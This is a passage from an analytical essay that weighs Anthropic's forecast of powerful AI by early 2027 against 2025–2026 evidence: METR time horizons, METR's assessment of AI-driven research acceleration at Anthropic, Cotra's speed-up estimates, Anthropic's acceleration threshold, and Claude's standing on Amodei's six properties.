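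Greenblatt accepted that such a bend was possible but noted that Anthropic's date required an extreme version, with nearly all of the effect coming within the next two doublings. METR's researcher pointed out that the data do little to constrain this. In the AI Futures Project's later model, changing this one setting moves the predicted arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

### Models the public hadn't seen

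Anthropic's forecast was about when powerful AI would exist, and a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. The public trend could therefore understate what was already possible. The best example from 2025 is the Olympiad results, which came from models that were unreleased at the time.

Lifland and Jurkovic put the usual gap between internal and public models at 1.2 months, with an 80% interval of about a week to six months. At Claude's 2025 pace, a 1.2-month lead would raise the March 2027 projection from 91 hours to about 114, and a six-month lead would raise it to about 280. Either lead would shift the curve earlier by a fixed amount without making it steeper, and Greenblatt's timetable required a much steeper curve.

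A growing lead would be different, because a company whose secret models did its research could move ahead without outsiders noticing. Nothing public suggested this at the end of 2025. Anthropic's survey and test results for Opus 4.5 covered only the model it was about to sell, but its employees would have had reason to mention a much stronger one, if it existed, when defending such a bold forecast. Amodei also told Patel that the country of geniuses did not exist yet.

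### From code to everything else

Amodei's forecast also relied on skill spreading from coding to other fields. In the Patel interview, he compared reinforcement learning with the earlier stage of training on text. OpenAI's GPT-1, which learned from a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of writing, and broad ability appeared only when GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the internet. Companies had started reinforcement learning with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and were now adding many other tasks. Amodei expected broad ability to appear in the same way and said it was already appearing.

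The weak point is that reinforcement learning needs something to reward. A program passes its tests or fails, and a mathematical answer is right or wrong, but a plan for a Mars mission, a novel, or a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR is much harder to score. Amodei named these three examples as the main source of technical doubt, even on a ten-year timeline. Two of them, novels and scientific discovery, are central to the definition of powerful AI.

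The evidence at the end of 2025 supported the doubters. Opus 4.5 had failed almost all of the mostly non-programming projects in the Remote Labor Index. Its large gain on ARC-AGI-2 was some sign of broader reasoning, but solving grid puzzles is very different from running a laboratory.

Patel also doubted that models could learn on the job. A human video editor spends months learning an employer's taste, while a language model starts each session with only what fits in its context. Amodei answered that coding agents hadn't needed this kind of learning, because they could read the whole project at once. Patel replied, more convincingly, that a software project is an unusually complete written record of what its programmers know, and that most jobs have nothing like it. Amodei thought that a context of a million tokens, which would take a person days or weeks to read, might be enough anyway,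 and that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within one or two years. Counting from February 2026, the early end of that range falls just before the forecast window closes.

Coding could still be the most important skill if it led to automated AI research, because the automated researchers could then work on the other fields. This is the most coherent route to powerful AI by early 2027, and Greenblatt's timetable follows it. But each stage has to finish before the next can help much, and the timetable leaves only about three months for everything after research engineering.

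### What Anthropic's leaders said about the date

Anthropic didn't withdraw its forecast during 2025. According to Greenblatt, Jack Clark confirmed in September that the company still held something like that view. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Clark and Amodei who expected powerful AI so soon, though many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. OpenAI's published goal for automated AI research was March 2028, a year later than Anthropic's forecast for more capable AI.

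Amodei had made one shorter-term forecast that outsiders could check, which was that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025 and perhaps essentially all of it by March 2026. Greenblatt judged in November that the first part had not come true. Amodei told Patel that it had, at Anthropic and at many of its customers, but he called it a very weak criterion, a view Greenblatt shared. A model can write nearly every line while people still decide what to build, check the results and fix what breaks, so even if the forecast had clearly come true, it would have been poor evidence that powerful AI was a year away.

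By early 2026, Amodei was giving wider ranges. In the January essay, he gave a range of one to two years. In the February interview, he said "maybe more like one to three", with roughly even odds, and was 90% confident that powerful AI would arrive within ten years. He also repeated "2026, maybe 2027" from the 2024 essay as a hunch, adding that an error of a year or two would not surprise him.

These statements don't fit together well. One to three years from February 2026 means February 2027 to February 2029, and only the first few months of that period fall in early 2027. If the chance of arrival in the whole period was about half, the chance of arrival by early 2027 must have been much lower, unless Amodei thought the earliest months were by far the most likely. Greenblatt had read the 2025 forecast as a probability of about 50%. Whatever probability Anthropic had in mind, its chief executive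 was no longer claiming one that high a year later.

Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if it believed its own forecast. Amodei answered that even after powerful AI exists, customers might take years to adopt it. Data centres take a year or two to build, and a company that ordered a trillion dollars' worth for 2027 could go bankrupt if revenue arrived a year late. This caution is sensible, but it makes Anthropic's spending weak evidence of when its leaders expected powerful AI.

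## 2026: what later models showed about the 2025 trend

Claude improved faster in 2026 than in 2025. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, and that AI had probably caused most of the speedup. The same month, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Epoch AI found that none of six leading models met the standard it expects of its own staff.

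### Horizons longer than METR could measure

After correcting the mistake in its curves, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of just under 12 hours. If Claude's horizon had kept doubling every 113 days, as it did in 2025, it would have been a little over eight hours by then. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was 70 minutes, compared with METR's first estimate of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. The correction explains some of that rise, but the result still makes it less likely that reliability had stalled.

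Two months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. METR added an early version of the model to its chart on 8 May, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The doubling times that seemed plausible at the end of 2025 predicted a horizon of 9 to 15 hours for early April, so Mythos Preview exceeded the whole range. Claude's horizon doubled at least once every 85 days from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, if METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 was right. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was near the top of METR's interval, at about 12 hours, there may have been no acceleration.

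*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score combining a model's results on many benchmarks, to estimate the time horizon that METR couldn't measure. The rise in that score from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview corresponds to about 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would increase it from 12 hours to 87. This is a long extrapolation, but a result from Anthropic's system card also suggests a longer horizon. Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours, whereas Opus 4.5 had failed the only 40-hour task in its card.

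Ryan Greenblatt's timetable for powerful AI by March 2027 required AI to do most day-long tasks inside an AI company by March 2026. If time horizons on a company's own work are about half as long as those METR measures, as Greenblatt guessed, Mythos Preview reached this milestone by April. That was about a month late, but about eight months earlier than Greenblatt himself had expected. The next milestones were two-week tasks in June and tasks of many months in September.

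OpenAI's records suggest that AI came nowhere near those later milestones. In November, the company reported on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that its agents completed 46% of the ones they were given in October without help, up from 23% in March. These figures don't cover Claude, and OpenAI's researchers may give the agents harder work as they improve. Even so, tasks of a few hours are far shorter than the many months those milestones require.

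*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such company records with horizons estimated from index scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's staff already know the project. That difference is unlikely to explain a factor of 33, so METR's horizons are a poor guide to the length of the jobs an AI company can hand over to its models.

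### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgment

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's results on an expanded set of tasks. Some should take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. METR estimates a doubling time of about 110 days (3.6 months), almost the same as Claude's 113 days in 2025. By this measure, progress was fast but had hardly accelerated. However, a single rate fitted to several years of models could hide a recent change, and the human times for the longest tasks are only estimates.

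Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The failed test designs matter more for the forecast. Deciding what is worth measuring, and how, is similar to deciding which experiment to run, and AI must be able to choose experiments before it can take over AI research. This skill is also hard to train with reinforcement learning, because people may need months to find out whether a research direction was good.

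### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. The team did not try the unreleased models.

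The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from all the available scores, so it can put a model that has saturated the old benchmarks on the same scale as one that was never tested on the new ones.

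METR found that Claude's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

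When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the later change could have looked bigger because Anthropic's progress was slow before late 2025, or because models were fitted too closely to the benchmarks. Progress across the whole industry was not slow in that earlier period, though. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about when METR's comparison period begins.

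METR concluded overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 times or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

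If AI accounts for four-fifths of a doubling in the pace of progress, it was speeding up progress by about 80% by October. Amodei had put its contribution at 15% to 20% in February. Even if it had tripled every six months from 15%, which seemed optimistic at the start of the year, it would have reached only about 65% by October. The feedback loop in Amodei's argument had barely begun in 2025, but METR's estimate suggests it was strong by late 2026.

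Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Anthropic's incentives were mixed, because a high estimate makes its models look more dangerous but the company more valuable, and it was about to sell shares to the public.

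### Was Opus 4.5 the start of a faster trend?

Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, just after the point where METR's data show progress speeding up. A rival explanation is that the trend never changed and that Mythos Preview was a single large jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this defensible for the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out because they also follow the steeper line. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors.)

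The two explanations can also be combined. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that later progress still fit a line 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay also noticed that two unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably versions of the same models. If so, they add less independent evidence than they seem to.

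A much larger training run could have caused a jump, after which progress might have slowed again. One outside guess was that Mythos took around 10^27 operations to train. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan wrote "most", so Mythos may have been an exception, but his account fits METR's finding that training compute was not the cause.

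Opus 4.5 looks more like the start of a faster trend than the end of the old one. The next two models whose horizons METR estimated were also above the 2025 trend line, so the high score in November was probably not just luck. But in METR's first results, the jump from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 implied a doubling in roughly six weeks. The new trend is much slower than that, and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is almost unchanged from 2025.

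AI assistance probably contributed little to Opus 4.5's gains, given METR's view of what drove progress in late 2025. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that part of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

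The first separates two sources of progress, better software (algorithms and model designs) and more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra speed. Suppose software normally provides a share *s* of progress and the total now grows *a* times as fast. Software must then improve faster by this factor:

software speed-up = (*a* − 1 + *s*) / *s*

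With *a* at 2 and *s* at one half, the factor is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Second, researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so software progress grows with the square root of labour. To make software progress two to three times as fast without more experiments, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.

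The third step is diminishing returns, which mean that keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra thinks that after several months at that pace, the speed-up may need to be about tenfold, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day. This is more useful than having ten colleagues.

The table applies the first two steps to other estimates of the acceleration, assuming that AI caused all of it.

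| Overall progress compared with before | Researcher speed-up if software is half of normal progress | Researcher speed-up if software is four-fifths |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 2.6× | 1.9× |
| 1.4× | 3.2× | 2.3× |
| 2× | 9× | 5.1× |
| 3× | 25× | 12× |

The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate, and METR's range covers nearly the whole table. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, which favours the right-hand column and would roughly halve the speed-up needed to double progress. In an older rule of thumb, from *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, software accounts for only two-fifths of progress. With the same square-root assumption, doubling progress would then require a speed-up of about 12 times.

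More direct measurements are lower. In July, METR (2026) estimated that an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic would have multiplied researchers' overall output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8, if coding had taken half their time. This assumes that the new code was as good as the old, and it leaves out any help with other work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If Fable 5 made people ten times as fast as they would be without AI, Opus 4.6 would have to make them more than five times as fast on the same task. Anthropic's staff also had stronger unreleased models, so their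 speed-up may be larger.

Cotra points out that a tenfold speed-up is close to the roughly 12-fold average that Anthropic's employees reported. That average came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Programmers in METR's first trial could not tell whether AI was speeding them up. A fair reading of the evidence is a speed-up of three to ten times.

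Cotra also warns that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but is less sure that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. Doubled progress means that a shortage of chips for experiments isn't yet cancelling out most of the extra labour. The shortage could become serious later, and some better algorithms may appear only in larger training runs.

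*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Even an aggressive extrapolation can fall later than Anthropic's date for powerful AI. In one that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.

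### The acceleration threshold

Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which resembles AI R&D-5, the highest threshold in its 2025 policy. Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

Over about three months, Anthropic moved towards saying that it had met the threshold. In August, it said in a public report that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic called a speed-up above 2 plausible in the private version, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning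 threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

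The statement is therefore partly a forecast. It still counts as evidence, because a company can face legal consequences for misleading investors in such a filing and METR had reached a similar view of the pace.

Anthropic reached this point without a model that could do research alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described early "signs of life". The 2025 policy had ranked automating a junior researcher below dramatic acceleration, suggesting that it would come first. Instead, AI sped up research a great deal while people still directed it, as METR had warned might happen.

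### Powerful AI, property by property

As of early December 2026, Claude does not have all six properties in Amodei's definition of powerful AI. It is close on some, and the evidence for the rest is uneven.

The strongest result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November. The hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859 and was one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Amodei gives proving unsolved theorems as an example under his first property of powerful AI.

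That property also requires Nobel-level ability in most other relevant fields, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July, beat its predecessor on all of the company's life-science tests, including by about 10 percentage points in organic chemistry. But these tests use set questions, and answering them is very different from making discoveries that win Nobel Prizes.

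The clearest evidence against Nobel-level ability comes from tests on ordinary office research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

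The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes it harder for them to improve a draft without help. The tasks are a narrow sample because they came from one organisation, and Epoch AI couldn't test Anthropic's stronger models. But the models were held only to the standard of a competent employee, far below that of a Nobel laureate.

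Claude also falls short on the third property, completing work alone for days or weeks. Mythos Preview could finish some week-long research tasks, but Anthropic acknowledged in July that Opus 5 had "important limitations on long-running, autonomous research tasks". Even the Riemann proof was a collaboration, and in Zvi Mowshowitz's account, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

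The second property is using every channel open to a remote worker more skillfully than the most capable people. Claude has scored above the student baseline on OSWorld, and Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best score on the harder OSWorld 2.0 at little more than a third of the cost. Neither result compares Claude with experts, so Claude may have reached ordinary human skill with a computer but not the level Amodei described.

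The fourth property, controlling tools and laboratory equipment through a computer, is partly in place. In one test, Opus 5 had to rebuild a machine part in design software from a drawing it could not view directly. It wrote an image-processing program to read the drawing and rebuilt the part. Running a laboratory is harder because experiments can fail in ways that don't show up on a screen.

The last two properties concern speed, numbers and teamwork. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, and Anthropic sells a mode of Opus 5 that runs about 2.5 times faster than normal. Together, these speedups could make some work at least ten times faster than a human's, which is Amodei's minimum. Whether Anthropic could run millions of copies depends on its chips. Copies of Claude could already divide up a search in 2025, but longer projects,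 where an agent has to notice when another agent's work is wrong, are still difficult.

The Riemann proof and Epoch AI's results are compatible because they involve different kinds of work. Lean can check whether each step of a proof is valid, so a model can try huge numbers of ideas and keep the ones that work. An analyst has no such checker for deciding which finding matters, and most of the fields in Amodei's definition depend at least partly on such decisions.
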